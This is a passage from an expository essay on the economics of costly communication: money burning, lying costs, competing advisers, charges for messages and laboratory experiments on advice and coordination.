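
If the adviser burns money in every state, he is always worse off than with free advice, even when the truth is 10 and he most wants her to know it (he loses 21 instead of 20.25). On average he destroys 10 and loses another 1 because she won't invest the extra thousand. His total loss of 11 compares with 4.08 for free advice and 9.33 for conveying nothing. A different bias wouldn't make burning money better for him on average, because in this example the average amount burned is always at least three times what he loses from the vagueness of free advice. He still burns it if she expects him to, because otherwise she assumes that the truth is 0, and he would lose 121 when it is really 10.

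In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2006) found an error in the main theorem about adding burned money to free advice. The error does not affect the example used here, and he confirmed that burning money can reveal everything the adviser knows in the general model too. But he also proved that, except in knife-edge cases, burning money cannot make words informative if they would convey nothing without it. With a bias of 4, the client could learn from how much the adviser burned, but not from anything the adviser said alongside it. If the adviser has very little money to burn, the possible outcomes are close to those of free advice.

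### Charging for exaggeration instead

Suppose somebody will later find out the truth and charge the adviser 2 for every thousand dollars by which he overstated it. The client can now take his word. When the truth is 3, he could claim 4 and get the investment he wants, but that would save him 1 and cost him 2. Overstating by 0.1 would save him 0.19 and cost him 0.2. So he tells the truth and pays nothing. The rate is the same as for burned money, but it applies only to the overstatement, not the whole amount. A rating page that makes extreme scores slow to enter is closer to burned money, because people with honest but extreme opinions also have to wait.

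To work, a charge of this sort must rise sharply as soon as a claim departs from the truth. Many real lying costs probably don't, since a slight exaggeration is hard to detect and easy to forgive. Kartik's squared lying cost, *k*(*m* − *t*)² for a claim of *m*, doesn't either, so a small exaggeration carries almost no penalty. As a result, nearly every adviser exaggerates and the listener allows for it.

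*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses the case where the best investment has no upper limit, which makes the arithmetic easiest. In high states, the adviser exaggerates by about *b*/*k*. If he raised his claim by a small amount *d*, she would invest *d* more, which would save him about 2*bd*. But stretching a lie of size *b*/*k* by *d* costs him 2*k* × (*b*/*k*) × *d*, which is the same amount. With a bias of 1 and *k* = 0.25, he claims about 24 when the truth is 20, and she subtracts 4 and invests 20. If he honestly said 20, she would still subtract 4 and invest 16. The exaggeration is zero at the bottom of the scale and reaches 3 when the truth is about 2.5.

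The adviser gains nothing from these lies, but he would do worse if he stopped telling them. In high states they cost him about *b*²/*k*. When *b* is 1, that is 4 if *k* is 0.25 and only 1 if *k* is 1. Lowering *k* therefore raises the total cost of his lies, because he tells bigger ones.

Because the scale has a maximum, the adviser eventually runs out of higher numbers to claim. Kartik proves that if the cost of lying is smooth, the adviser must therefore send the top message for some of the highest states, however large *k* is. On a scale from 0 to 10, with a bias of 1 and *k* = 0.25, the listener can work out the true state exactly up to about 6.2. For higher states he always claims 10 and she invests 8.1.

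The table compares the possible outcomes for a bias of 1. The adviser's loss includes whatever he spends on burning or lying.

| What the adviser does | Client's average squared error | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys nothing | 8.33 | 9.33 |
| Talks freely, with a cut-off at 3 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Talks below 6, burns money above | 1.05 | 8.15 |
| Burns money in every state | 0 | 11.00 |
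| Exaggerates at a lying cost of *k* = 0.25 | 0.45 | 3.31 |

Both parties do better with the lying cost than with free talk. The adviser loses 1.86 to the lying cost but gains more than that from being understood. The lying cost also keeps messages informative when the parties' interests differ more. Free talk conveys nothing once the bias reaches 2.5, but with *k* = 0.25 messages convey some information until the bias reaches 5.

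Lying costs can also change who should make the decision. If the client let the adviser choose the amount, he would invest 1 too much every time and her squared error would be 1. That is better than listening to free advice, which gives an error of 3.08, but worse than listening to an adviser with lying costs, which gives 0.45. Kartik's calculations suggest that a *k* of 0.25 is enough to make listening better than handing over the decision, whatever the adviser's bias.

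Some listeners don't correct for an adviser's bias. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani consider an analyst who addresses a whole market in which a fraction *q* of investors believe whatever they hear. He can lie without penalty and cares about the average response, so if his bias is *b*, he exaggerates by *b*/*q*. With a bias of 1 and a fifth of investors credulous, he adds 5. Sophisticated investors subtract the 5 and invest the right amount, the credulous invest 5 too much, and the average is 1 too much, as he wanted. When fewer investors are credulous, he has to mislead each of them more to move the average by the same amount. This gives regulators a reason to separate research departments from investment banking, which would protect credulous investors and make no difference to those who already correct for the exaggeration.

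### Two advisers who want opposite things

A listener who distrusts one adviser may look for another with the opposite bias. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models a decision maker choosing between two options, such as buying a company or not buying it. Two advisers both know what the company is worth relative to its price. One is biased towards buying and the other against it. Each pays a cost that rises with the size of his misstatement, whether or not he gets the decision he wants.

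Suppose one adviser wants a buyer to purchase a company and the other opposes the purchase. Getting his way is worth 9 to each adviser, misstating the company's value costs the square of the misstatement, and the buyer follows whichever report is further from the price. If the company is worth 2 more than its price, the opponent would have to report a value more than 2 below the price to win. That misstatement of over 4 would cost him over 16 for a prize of 9, so he may as well tell the truth, and so may his rival. If the company is worth only 1 more than its price, a misstatement of slightly over 2 would beat a truthful rival and cost only slightly over 4, so neither adviser can safely be honest any longer.

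In these closer cases, Vaccari finds that each adviser sometimes tells the truth and sometimes misreports, unpredictably. If both recommend the same choice, the decision maker can work out the exact state, even if their numbers differ. If they recommend opposite choices, she knows that at least one is misreporting and that the truth lies between their reports. When the two advisers are evenly matched and the cost of lying rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie, big lies are more common than small ones.

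Competition helps most where a wrong choice would do most harm, because the advisers are always truthful when one option is far better than the other. By contrast, a single adviser reporting on a limited scale is least informative near the top of that scale. This difference arises partly because the decision maker in Vaccari's model chooses between only two options and the advisers can always exaggerate further. Even with competition, advisers misreport in every equilibrium of the model. In some equilibria the decision maker always learns enough to choose correctly, but Vaccari argues that these are implausible because they depend on abrupt jumps in her beliefs.

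Vaccari applies the result to courts. Earlier work had shown that when parties can hide evidence but can't falsify it, hearing two opposed parties always beats having a judge investigate. He shows that this ranking can reverse when parties can falsify evidence at a cost. It also matters whether parties pay to falsify evidence or to report it. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* studies parties who reveal facts selectively and pay to report them. It finds that they typically never reveal everything, and that the decision maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

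### What advisers did in the laboratory

These models allow so many outcomes that we can't tell from theory alone whether advisers will talk, burn money or do both. de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested this with students at the University of Amsterdam. In each of 45 rounds, an adviser saw a number between 0 and 10 and sent a decision maker a free message from the same range. He could also burn up to 100 points. The decision maker saw the message and the amount burned, then chose an action. Both started each round with 60 points and lost points according to the formulas above, so the decision maker wanted her action to match the number and the adviser wanted it to exceed the number by the bias. Players kept their roles but changed partners, and they could look up the last ten rounds played by everyone in their group. The bias was 1, 2 or 4, with 60 students in each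 treatment.

The table gives results for the last 20 rounds. The predictions are for the most informative outcome possible when talk is free and nobody minds lying.

| Bias | Advisers who burned anything when the number was above 7.5 | Average gap between number and action | Predicted gap | Correlation of number and action | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.81 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
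| 2 | 38% | 1.64 | 2.04 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 42% | 2.45 | 2.51 | 0.30 | 0 |

Decision makers learned more than the theory of free talk predicts. This result was clear when the bias was 1 and less certain when it was 2. When the bias was 4, the average gap was about the same as if they had ignored the adviser, although the correlation was still reliably above zero.

Only a minority of advisers burned anything. When the number was below 2.5, the share was between 2 and 19 per cent, depending on the treatment. Advisers burned more when the number was high, especially when the bias was large, but the amounts were small. With a bias of 1, nobody burned more than 5 points, though full separation would have required burning 15 to 20 when the number was above 7.5. With a bias of 4, full separation would have required burning 60 to 80 points for numbers above 7.5, but only 14 per cent of advisers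 with those numbers burned more than 10.

Burning small amounts did make advisers somewhat more credible. Among those who sent a message above 9, advisers with a bias of 1 exaggerated by 0.54 less for each point they burned, and decision makers reduced their discount by 0.52. With a bias of 4, exaggeration fell by 0.15 per point, but decision makers reduced their discount by only 0.09, less than they should have. Advisers with numbers above 7.5 earned slightly more on average when they burned something, though the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only with a bias of 4. Advisers with lower numbers earned less when they burned something. This fits the idea that burning money becomes useful when an adviser has reached the top of the message scale and can't make his words any stronger.

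De Haan and colleagues tested whether students understood what burning was for by running the game with 40 more students and a bias of 1, allowing no messages for the first 20 rounds. Advisers soon began to burn about 1 point for each unit of the number, and later 1.1. This was roughly half of what theory requires, but it showed that they understood burning well enough to use it. When messages became available, burning shrank almost at once and had nearly vanished by the end.

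The researchers then compared the messages and burning with several theoretical models. Kartik's model of lying costs, in which nobody burns money, fitted best. Its advisers exaggerate moderately, can be told apart at low numbers and bunch together at 10, and its listeners subtract something from what they hear, as the students did. A version that adds money burning can explain why some advisers burned, but it predicts far too much burning. A large lying cost reduces the predicted amounts, but the model then predicts less exaggeration than the advisers showed.

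This is good evidence of how people behave but weaker evidence of why. Nobody charged the students for lying, so the researchers inferred the cost from how far advisers exaggerated. Their estimates of *k* fell from 0.23 with a bias of 1 to about 0.15 with the larger biases. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to lie to those whose interests are close to their own. But an adviser who thinks that some listeners are credulous also has a reason to exaggerate less, since a credulous listener who heard 10 would invest more than even the adviser wants. Advisers also exaggerated a little more in the later rounds, which might mean that some of their early honesty came from inexperience. With a bias of 4, a model in which advice conveys no information explained the decision makers' actions about as well as Kartik's did.

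### Sincere mistakes

Every adviser in these models, and in the experiment, knows the truth. If he instead has only an estimate, and the losses are squares, as above, he behaves as though his best estimate were the truth. An adviser with a bias of 1 whose research points to an investment of 8 will burn 16, and the client will correctly infer that his estimate is 8, undistorted by his bias.

The listener does not learn whether the adviser is any good at research. Suppose his research is right half the time and otherwise produces a random figure between 0 and 10. When it gives 8, her best investment is 6.5, halfway between 8 and the overall average of 5. If he knows how unreliable he is, he makes the same adjustment and burns 13, and she invests the right amount. If he thinks he is an expert, he burns 16, as a real expert would, just as an overconfident adviser pays a flat fee.

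A lying cost doesn't catch a mistaken adviser who believes his own figure, because he isn't lying. A penalty based on the outcome would catch him, but it won't deter him if he is sure of his figure, because he doesn't expect to pay it. Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias doesn't help if both have misread the same accounts, because their reports would agree and the client would take the agreement as proof.

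## Costly messages when adviser and listener want the same thing

The retired accountant who warns a stranger off the mining shares has nothing to sell. He wants her to choose well, and his only reason to keep quiet is the cost of speaking. When all advisers are like him, charging them to speak can't improve their motives. It still changes who speaks, because advisers differ in how much they know and most have some idea of how well informed they are.

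### How a cost sorts advisers by confidence

Suppose a listener must choose between two options and is right 60 per cent of the time on her own. An adviser values a correct choice by her at 10, and speaking costs him 2. If he is right with probability *p* and she follows his advice, he raises her chance of choosing correctly by *p* − 0.6, which is worth 10(*p* − 0.6) to him. That covers the cost only if *p* is at least 0.8, so advisers who are less than 80 per cent accurate stay silent. In general, an adviser speaks if

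*p* ≥ *a* + *c*/*v*,

where *a* is the listener's own accuracy, *c* is the cost of speaking and *v* is what a correct choice by her is worth to him. Nobody has to check claims or punish mistakes. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time keeps quiet because a ten-point improvement in her chances is worth only 1 to him.

The listener has more at stake than the adviser. If a correct choice gains her 30 and the adviser 10, their combined gain covers the advice's cost of 2 once it raises her chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 65 per cent. Advice is therefore worth giving from 65 per cent accuracy upward, but advisers below 80 per cent stay silent. An adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time would lose 0.5 by speaking, while the listener would gain 4.5. Economists call this under-provision, and it happens here because the adviser gets only a quarter of the benefit.

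The cost can make the listener's choices worse even though it makes the advice better. Suppose advisers' accuracy is spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, and one adviser is available for each decision. If speaking is free, advisers below 60 per cent stay silent, because they want her to choose well and know that she is right 60 per cent of the time alone. The other four-fifths speak and are right 80 per cent of the time, so she is right 76 per cent of the time overall. At a cost of 2, only two-fifths speak. They are right 90 per cent of the time, but she now makes most decisions alone, and her overall accuracy falls to 72 per cent. When a single adviser shares her aims and knows how accurate he is, any advice that the cost removes would have helped her.

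Charging advisers to speak can be more useful when they misjudge their own accuracy. An adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time but believes he is right 75 per cent of the time will speak if it is free, and the listener will do worse by following him. A cost of 2 silences him. Like any flat fee, it does not stop the most overconfident advisers, and it also silences an expert who underestimates his accuracy at 75 per cent. The fee screens advisers by confidence, so it selects for accuracy only to the extent that more confident advisers are more accurate.

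A cost may also help when there are many advisers, because reading takes time and one message can distract from another. A price on messages can improve the selection of advice and reduce congestion while also discarding useful information. Which effect is largest depends on the task, as the experiments in this section show.

### Waiting for somebody else to speak

A second adviser can leave the listener worse off if each adviser hopes that the other will pay. Suppose two advisers are each right 85 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently, and value a correct choice by the listener at 10. An adviser on his own would always speak, because speaking costs him 2 and raises her accuracy from 60 to 85 per cent, which is worth 2.5 to him. Once one adviser has spoken, a second opinion raises her accuracy only to about 87.6 per cent, which is worth 0.26.

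The two advisers could agree that one of them always speaks, but strangers can't easily arrange that. If they behave alike and can't coordinate, each free-rides on the other, and the stable outcome is for each to speak about 22 per cent of the time. The listener then hears nothing in 60 per cent of cases and is right only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when she had one adviser.

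*Speech is Silver; Silence is Golden* (2013) reports this sort of waiting in an experiment in which players had to coordinate. Players waited for somebody else to send a message first when messages cost something, but not when they were free. Games with no messages, or with messages in only one direction, were also much more common when messages cost something.

### Who sends and who listens in a group

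Wilson (2014), in *Costly Communication in Groups*, models people who can be both advisers and listeners. Every member of a group has to choose between A and B, and the same option is right for everyone. Each member first receives private evidence, which leaves some of them confident and others with no idea. All of them then decide, at the same time, whether to send a message saying "A" or "B" and whether to listen to the messages of others. Sending has one cost. Listening has another, which is the same however many messages arrive. Before these costs, a member's payoff is

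*α* × (1 if his own choice is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − *α*) × (the share of other members who choose correctly).

A larger *α* gives him more reason to listen and less reason to send. Nobody has a reason to lie.

In equilibrium, members send messages if their confidence is above one threshold and listen if it is below another, because better-informed members have more to tell and less to learn. If the listening threshold is higher than the sending threshold, members with confidence between the two do both.

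Members send too few messages for the good of the group because each counts only part of the benefit to others, and because each message matters less when others are likely to send one. When messages are scarce, listening is less worthwhile, which further reduces the value of sending. Silence is also always an equilibrium, since nobody sends a message that nobody will hear. Wilson shows that a subsidy funded by dues collected in advance could make the best outcome achievable, but it would not rule out silence.

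He tested the model on 220 students at New York University, who played 30 rounds in groups of five that changed each round. Half the time, a student received no evidence. Otherwise she received evidence and knew its accuracy, which was equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent. She earned 100 points for a correct choice and 25 for each correct choice by another member of her group. Sending and listening each cost either 5 or 25 points. Students set their two thresholds before they saw their evidence.

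At the high price, sending a message pays only if it leads, on average, to at least one more correct choice among the other four members, and listening pays only if it raises the listener's own chance of being right by at least 25 percentage points. Students who never communicated would be right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the best possible use of free messages would raise that to about 82 per cent. The table shows net gain on a scale where 0 is the result of deciding alone and 100 is that best possible result. The observed figures are for the last ten rounds.

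| Cost of sending / listening | Send above this confidence: predicted | Observed | Listen below this confidence: predicted | Observed | Net gain: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 74% | 78% | 83% | 71% | 80 | 60 |
| 25 / 5 | 95% | 87% | 73% | 67% | 20 | 36 |
| 5 / 25 | 76% | 82% | 51% | 60% | 31 | 9 |
| 25 / 25 | never send | 86% | never listen | 61% | 0 | −28 |

Students communicated less when the price was higher, but the difference was smaller than predicted. They communicated less than predicted when it was cheap and more than predicted when it was expensive. Raising the price of sending from 5 to 25 while listening stayed cheap improved selection. If everyone had used the average threshold, messages would have been right 94 per cent of the time instead of 89. But the chance that at least one of the other four members sent a message would have fallen from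 63 to 42 per cent. This drop outweighed the improvement in accuracy, since the net gain fell from 60 to 36.

It would have fallen further if students had pursued their own payoffs as closely as the theory assumes. When sending was expensive and listening cheap, they sent more often than their own payoffs justified. This made up for part of the under-provision, and the group did better than predicted. Wilson describes the extra sending as a transfer from the informed to the uninformed.

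Listening costs did more damage than sending costs, although the model predicted the reverse. One reason is that students gave too little weight to what they heard. At the thresholds they actually used, messages were right about 90 per cent of the time, so a student whose own evidence contradicted a message should have trusted that evidence only if it was at least as accurate. But students began to prefer their own evidence once it was about 75 per cent accurate. Some therefore paid to hear a message and then wrongly ignored it.

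When both costs were high, communicating left the group worse off than not communicating. Slightly better choices earned the average student 5 or 6 points a round, but she spent about 17 on communication. In the last ten rounds, 65 per cent of students in this treatment earned less than the average for people who never communicate. Wilson takes this as support for ideas such as email-free days.

Wilson's experiment is weaker evidence against charging advisers, because most of the students' spending went on listening. At the average thresholds, they listened in about 61 per cent of rounds and sent messages in only 14 per cent, so listening took roughly four-fifths of what they spent. In an earlier experiment by McCubbins and Rodriguez, which Wilson describes, group discussion worked best when it was free or when only sending cost anything. When listening was costly, groups earned less than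 those that could not communicate. The points that Wilson's students spent also disappeared. If a website returned the fees it collected to its users, they would keep the small improvement in their choices without the net loss.

### What a penny a message did to teams

Wilson's students could take in any number of messages as easily as one, but *Silence is Golden* (Charness, Cooper and Grossman, 2015) studied a task in which messages could interfere with the listener's work. The 432 participants at Florida State University solved nonograms, grid puzzles in which players use the numbers beside each row and column to work out which cells to fill. After five small practice puzzles, they had nine minutes for each of five larger ones. Some worked alone and the rest worked in teams of four, which changed after every puzzle. One member of each team, the leader, filled in the grid, while the three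 followers could see it and advise the leader by typed chat. All members of a team earned the same amount for each puzzle, either $3 if it was solved and nothing if it wasn't, or $5 if it was solved and $1 if it wasn't. Chat was free in some sessions, and in others each message cost its sender one cent.

Under the threshold rule, a follower who earns $3 more from a solved puzzle should send a message that costs one cent if it raises the chance of a solution by at least a third of a percentage point. Yet the price cut the average follower's relevant messages by 71 per cent, from 1.62 to 0.47 a minute. Being charged anything at all probably made followers hesitate, though they may instead have thought most of their advice almost worthless.

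Teams with free chat solved only 11 per cent of puzzles in less than half the available time, compared with 29 per cent for people working alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experimenters had given the leader's role to weaker players in about half of the team sessions. After adjusting for ability, they estimated that the one-cent price on messages raised a team's chance of a fast solution by about 12 percentage points, making teams about as fast as individuals. Teams that solved a puzzle did so about 42 seconds sooner when messages had a price.

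The gain was much smaller over the full nine minutes. Individuals, teams with free chat and teams with priced chat all solved 61 or 62 per cent of puzzles, and the price had no statistically significant effect on whether a team found the solution. Teams with free chat caught up after about 400 seconds. The penny charge therefore helps teams that are short of time, but probably not those that have longer to work.

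Better selection explains little of the improvement. Followers made 5.08 correct suggestions and 0.49 wrong ones a minute when chat was free, and 2.65 correct and 0.23 wrong when it had a price. The share of suggestions that were wrong barely changed, from 9 to 8 per cent, but the total fell, which suggests that the price worked mainly by relieving congestion. The lost information seems to have mattered little, because correct suggestions had almost no measurable effect on success. Wrong ones seemed to do great harm. Each additional wrong suggestion a minute was associated with a drop of 29 percentage points in the chance of solving the puzzle.

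That last figure comes from comparing teams, not from the price the experimenters imposed, and a team in trouble may attract more bad suggestions. Charness and colleagues addressed a similar worry about the total number of messages by predicting it from how much the same followers had written in other rounds with other leaders. More messages still went with worse results. Reading time probably doesn't explain this, since the average message was only 17 characters long. However, a nonogram requires many small steps, and one wrong cell can mislead the solver about the next.

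Followers also got around the price by putting more suggestions into each message, an average of 5.94 instead of 3.14. The number of messages fell by nearly three-quarters, but the number of suggestions fell by only about half. Each message did about twice as much harm as before. Charness and colleagues think this is why the large fall in messages produced only a modest gain.

Among people who had solved fewer than two of the practice puzzles, those who led teams with free chat solved 58 per cent of the larger puzzles, while those who worked alone solved 30 per cent. A listener with poor judgment has more to gain from advice, so she would lose the most if a price stopped followers from sending any messages.

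### Charging by the word

If the charge rises with the length of a message, advisers can't avoid it by writing fewer, longer ones. Duffy, Hartwig and Smith (2013), in *Costly and discrete communication*, used such a charge with 48 students at Rutgers University–Camden. A sender saw a whole number between −3 and 3 and tried to convey it to a receiver. He could send a blank message for free, or one or two words, each either "High" or "Low". This gave him seven possible messages, as many as there were numbers. Each word cost 10, 30, 50 or 96 points. The receiver earned up to 100 points for an accurate guess, and the sender earned the same amount minus the cost of his words.

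Senders used fewer words as the price rose, so a cost can make advice vaguer as well as rarer. But they still spent too much on words. At 96 points a word, a sender who knew how his partner would interpret each message should have used a word only for the two most extreme numbers, and would have earned a net average of 41 points. Senders actually averaged −6, although they could have avoided any loss by leaving every message blank. Receivers averaged 70 points, about what the theory predicted.

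The experimenters had shown both players' earnings on the screen to discourage generosity by letting senders see how much better receivers were doing. Senders may have been generous anyway, or they may have misjudged the value of a word. Either way, like the students in Wilson's expensive treatments, they gave more information than self-interest could explain. Models that assume purely self-interested advisers may therefore overestimate how much useful information goes unshared, at least in small laboratory groups.

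### When silence is informative

Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, studied messages about intentions in a stag hunt, a game in which two players both do best by taking a risk together. A player who chose the safe action got 800 points. One who chose the risky action got 1,000 if his partner did the same and nothing otherwise, so each had reason to fear that the other would play safe. Before choosing, each player could announce which action he planned to take or say nothing. The 250 participants, in Pittsburgh, played 40 rounds with changing partners.

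| Cost of an announcement | Players who announced the risky action | Players who chose the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements possible | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Charges of 10 and 100 points stopped most announcements but barely reduced coordination. In the last ten rounds, players chose the risky action 80 to 83 per cent of the time whether announcements cost 0, 10 or 100 points, but coordination collapsed when they cost 300.

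Blume and colleagues explain this by forward induction, which means inferring what someone intends from what he chose not to do. Suppose a player expects both of them to play safe and get 800. If an announcement costs 100 and would persuade his partner to take the risk, he could net 900 by announcing. If he stays silent, his partner can infer that he already expects them both to take the risk and get 1,000, so the partner takes it too, as he would after an announcement. At a cost of 300, nobody could gain by announcing, so his partner can infer nothing from silence. The pattern appeared in the first round, which suggests that players did not have to learn it by trial and error.

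An adviser's silence is rarely so helpful. The players needed to know only whether a partner meant to take the risk, and they had one obvious thing to announce. If the accountant says nothing about two companies, the listener can't tell which one he would have recommended.

Larger groups seem to find coordination harder when messages have a price. Kriss, Blume and Weber (2016), in *Coordination with decentralized costly communication*, tested policies a firm might adopt for its employees' messages. Even small charges on employees greatly reduced how many messages they sent. When employees bore only a small share of the cost, they sent more messages and more often coordinated well. Blume and colleagues describe the task as a weak-link game, in which the whole group depends on whoever contributes least. They compare the result with other evidence that people in large groups fail to foresee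 how much a costly message would help.

The harm also depends on who can start a discussion. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022), in *The Value of Consensus*, asked groups of five to decide which of two boxes of coloured balls they had in front of them. Each member had usually seen only one ball from the box, so they could gain by sharing what they had seen. A correct decision earned every member 100 points, but in some treatments each minute of discussion cost every member 20 or 60 points. Under majority rule, a discussion began only if at least three members wanted one. Under a veto rule, in which one box needed all five votes and the other won by default, all five had to want a discussion. Charging for discussion made groups under both rules significantly less likely to talk.

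A third rule required five votes for either box and let any single member open the discussion. Only one of 640 groups under this rule chose not to talk, and when talking was costly, these groups made the best decisions. The rule prevented reluctant members from blocking a discussion that another member thought worthwhile. But it also gave a group only 1 point if its members failed to agree, which was another reason to talk. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

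### Why the best informed may stay away

In Wilson's model, a confident member can speak without listening, and he gains when others choose correctly. *Selected Communication* (Stratton, 2026) removes both features. Two people face the same yes-or-no question, and each wants only his own answer to be right. They can learn from each other only if both pay a cost to meet, and if they do, they honestly share what they know.

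Suppose that, after seeing some private evidence, each of them is in one of five positions: 75 per cent sure of "yes", 60 per cent sure of "yes", undecided, 60 per cent sure of "no", or 75 per cent sure of "no". If they always met and pooled their evidence, each would be right 69.5 per cent of the time instead of 65 per cent. If the prize for a correct answer is 1, meeting would be worthwhile on average for both of them at any cost below 0.045.

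In Stratton's example, however, they never meet if there is any cost, even if it is only a tenth of a penny and the question is important. The most confident people drop out first. Someone who is 75 per cent sure of "yes" has nothing to gain, because the strongest contrary evidence he could hear would leave him evenly divided, so he stays at home. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of "yes" would change her mind only if she met a person who was 75 per cent sure of "no", but people that confident have all stayed at home, so she does too. That leaves only the undecided, who would learn nothing from one another, so they also stay at home.

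In Stratton's meetings, the cost drives away the best informed first, because people meet to learn and the confident have the least to learn. The reverse happens in Wilson's groups, where confident members speak because they care what others choose. A charge for sending a written warning is therefore more likely to select knowledgeable advisers than a charge for attending a meeting where everybody hopes to learn something.

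Sometimes the less informed leave first. Stratton adds a safe option that pays 7/8 whatever the answer is. Someone who is 75 per cent sure of an answer will now take the safe option if he meets nobody. If he meets another person who is 75 per cent sure of the same answer, together they are 90 per cent sure, which is enough to act on. Nobody less informed can become that confident, so when the cost is small only the best informed meet. Stratton gives the example of farmers, who may need two pieces of good news before they give up their usual planting method. In one study, farmers who had received more information about a new method were more likely to talk about it.

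He suggests this kind of selection is one reason useful farming techniques often spread slowly between neighbours who are not competing. In his model, evidence of middling quality spreads furthest, because people with very weak evidence have little to share and people with very strong evidence have no need to ask. When a group arranged in a line grows large and its members can meet only their neighbours, some information always fails to spread. In the two-person model, lowering the cost of meeting never makes anyone worse off, even when it brings in people who know less.

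Stratton acknowledges that reputation, social norms and altruism can all encourage people to share what they know. In his example, a little altruism is enough to get a person who is 75 per cent sure to attend the meeting. He learns nothing useful there, but if his partner always comes, he raises her chance of being right by ten percentage points on average by attending. At a cost of 0.01, he will go if he cares slightly more than a tenth as much about her being right as about being right himself.

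## Whether paying a cost shows a willingness to cooperate

The stranger who receives the retired accountant's warning doesn't know that he has nothing to sell. As far as she knows, he could be a rival investor who wants the share price to fall. If she can see that he spent three evenings on the company's accounts before writing to her, she may conclude that he knows his subject, that he wishes her well, or both. Theorists have modelled these two inferences separately.

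### Gifts that advertise ability

People sometimes give a whole group something useful, such as meat from a hunt, defence against a raid or a long analysis of a company's accounts, with no prospect of repayment in kind. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, proposed that such a gift can leave the giver better off because it shows a quality that others can't see directly, such as skill or strength, and so attracts allies.

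In their model, each member of a group can provide a benefit to all the others. Doing so costs a high-quality member *c* and a low-quality member a larger amount, *c*′. Everyone also picks an ally, preferably a high-quality one, and being picked is worth *s*. Suppose a fraction *p* of the group is of high quality, and only these members provide the benefit. Everyone then picks an ally from this fraction, so each provider can expect 1/*p* alliances, worth *s*/*p* in total. Honest signalling is an equilibrium if

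*c* < *s*/*p* < *c*′.

For example, suppose an alliance is worth 1 and providing the benefit costs high-quality members 2 and low-quality members 5. If a quarter of the group is of high quality, a provider gains 4, which covers a cost of 2 but not 5. If only a tenth is of high quality, the gain rises to 10 and low-quality members start to provide the benefit too. If 60 per cent are, the gain falls to 1.67 and even high-quality members stop. With these costs, honest signalling requires *p*, the high-quality share, to be between 20 and 50 per cent. Similarly, if a website charges advisers and readers divide their attention among those who pay, the fee that keeps out weak advisers probably depends on how many good ones there are.

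The same result can arise when everyone pays the same cost, provided that high-quality members gain more from each alliance. But a group in which nobody provides the benefit is also stable whenever providing it costs something. The act also doesn't have to help anyone. Men on the Meriam islands spear fish, which takes great skill and yields little food, and Kwakiutl Indians destroyed surplus goods in competitive feasts. Gintis and colleagues, who mention both examples, expect helpful signals to displace useless ones in many cases, partly because a useful gift attracts a bigger audience and partly because someone who provides a lot for the group may also have more to offer an ally.

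A forum member who posts a careful analysis of the mining company shows that he can read accounts, because a novice would have needed a week to write it. That doesn't mean he wants to help the reader, since the givers in this model act out of self-interest and a skilled analyst may own the shares he recommends.

### Help that shows concern for the listener

Among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, the best women hunters often take home only a small part of their catch. Women gain a reputation for generosity by giving away a larger proportion of what they catch, which is not always the largest amount. A large amount could just mean that the hunter is skilled. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, use this case to introduce a model in which making a sacrifice to help someone shows how much the helper values that person.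 They call this the helper's stake in the recipient's welfare.

Suppose a client is deciding whether to let an adviser manage her savings. If she refuses, neither of them gains anything. If she agrees and he serves her honestly, each gains $1,000. If he cheats her, he gains $1,500 and she loses $1,000. He counts each dollar she gains as worth *V* dollars to himself, where *V* can be anything from 1, if he values her money as much as his own, to −1, if he would like her to lose it. He will be honest if

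1,000 + 1,000*V* > 1,500 − 1,000*V*,

which means that *V* must be above 0.25.

The client can't see *V*, but the adviser can offer to do something for her first. Suppose he sorts out her taxes, which is worth $1,000 to her and costs him slightly more than $1,500 in time. Even an adviser who valued her money as highly as his own would lose by doing this purely as a favour, but it can make sense as a way of earning her trust. If he means to serve her honestly, he gains $1,000 and she gains $2,000 in all, so the work is worth 1,000 + 2,000*V* to him. That covers the cost if *V* is just above 0.25. If he means to cheat her, he gains $1,500 and she ends up where she started, so he can't cover the cost whatever *V* is. The advisers who do her taxes will therefore include practically everyone who would be honest and nobody who would cheat her.

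The cost is flat, like the website's fee, and it separates the two kinds of adviser because they gain different amounts from being trusted. An honest adviser counts the client's gain as well as his own, which could be why the retired accountant writes to strangers.

The required cost rises with the temptation to betray. An adviser who is indifferent to the client (*V* = 0) stays away only if the help costs more than he would gain by winning her trust and cheating her. If a commission raises that gain to $2,000, the help must cost more than $2,000. Fewer advisers will then pay it, because only those with *V* above 0.5 would still be honest.

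Barclay and colleagues also show that the sacrifice can work even when it doesn't benefit the recipient. If the adviser burned slightly more than $1,500, an indifferent cheat would still stay away. But an honest adviser with *V* at 0.4 would stay away too, because being trusted is worth only $1,400 to him. An adviser who wanted the client to lose money might pay, because cheating her is worth $2,000 to him at *V* = −0.5. In this example, helping the client is a better signal than wasting the money. The difference may not matter much on an investors' website, where most people with shares to sell probably don't care what happens to the buyer.

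The model does not require the adviser and client to meet again, so it is more relevant to strangers than models in which people cooperate for future rewards. However, the client has to know how much the adviser could gain by cheating her, and confidence tricksters rely on their victims underestimating this. If she thinks the gain is $1,500 but it is really $20,000, the free tax work is a cheap way for the adviser to get at her savings.

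### Trust from acts that do no good

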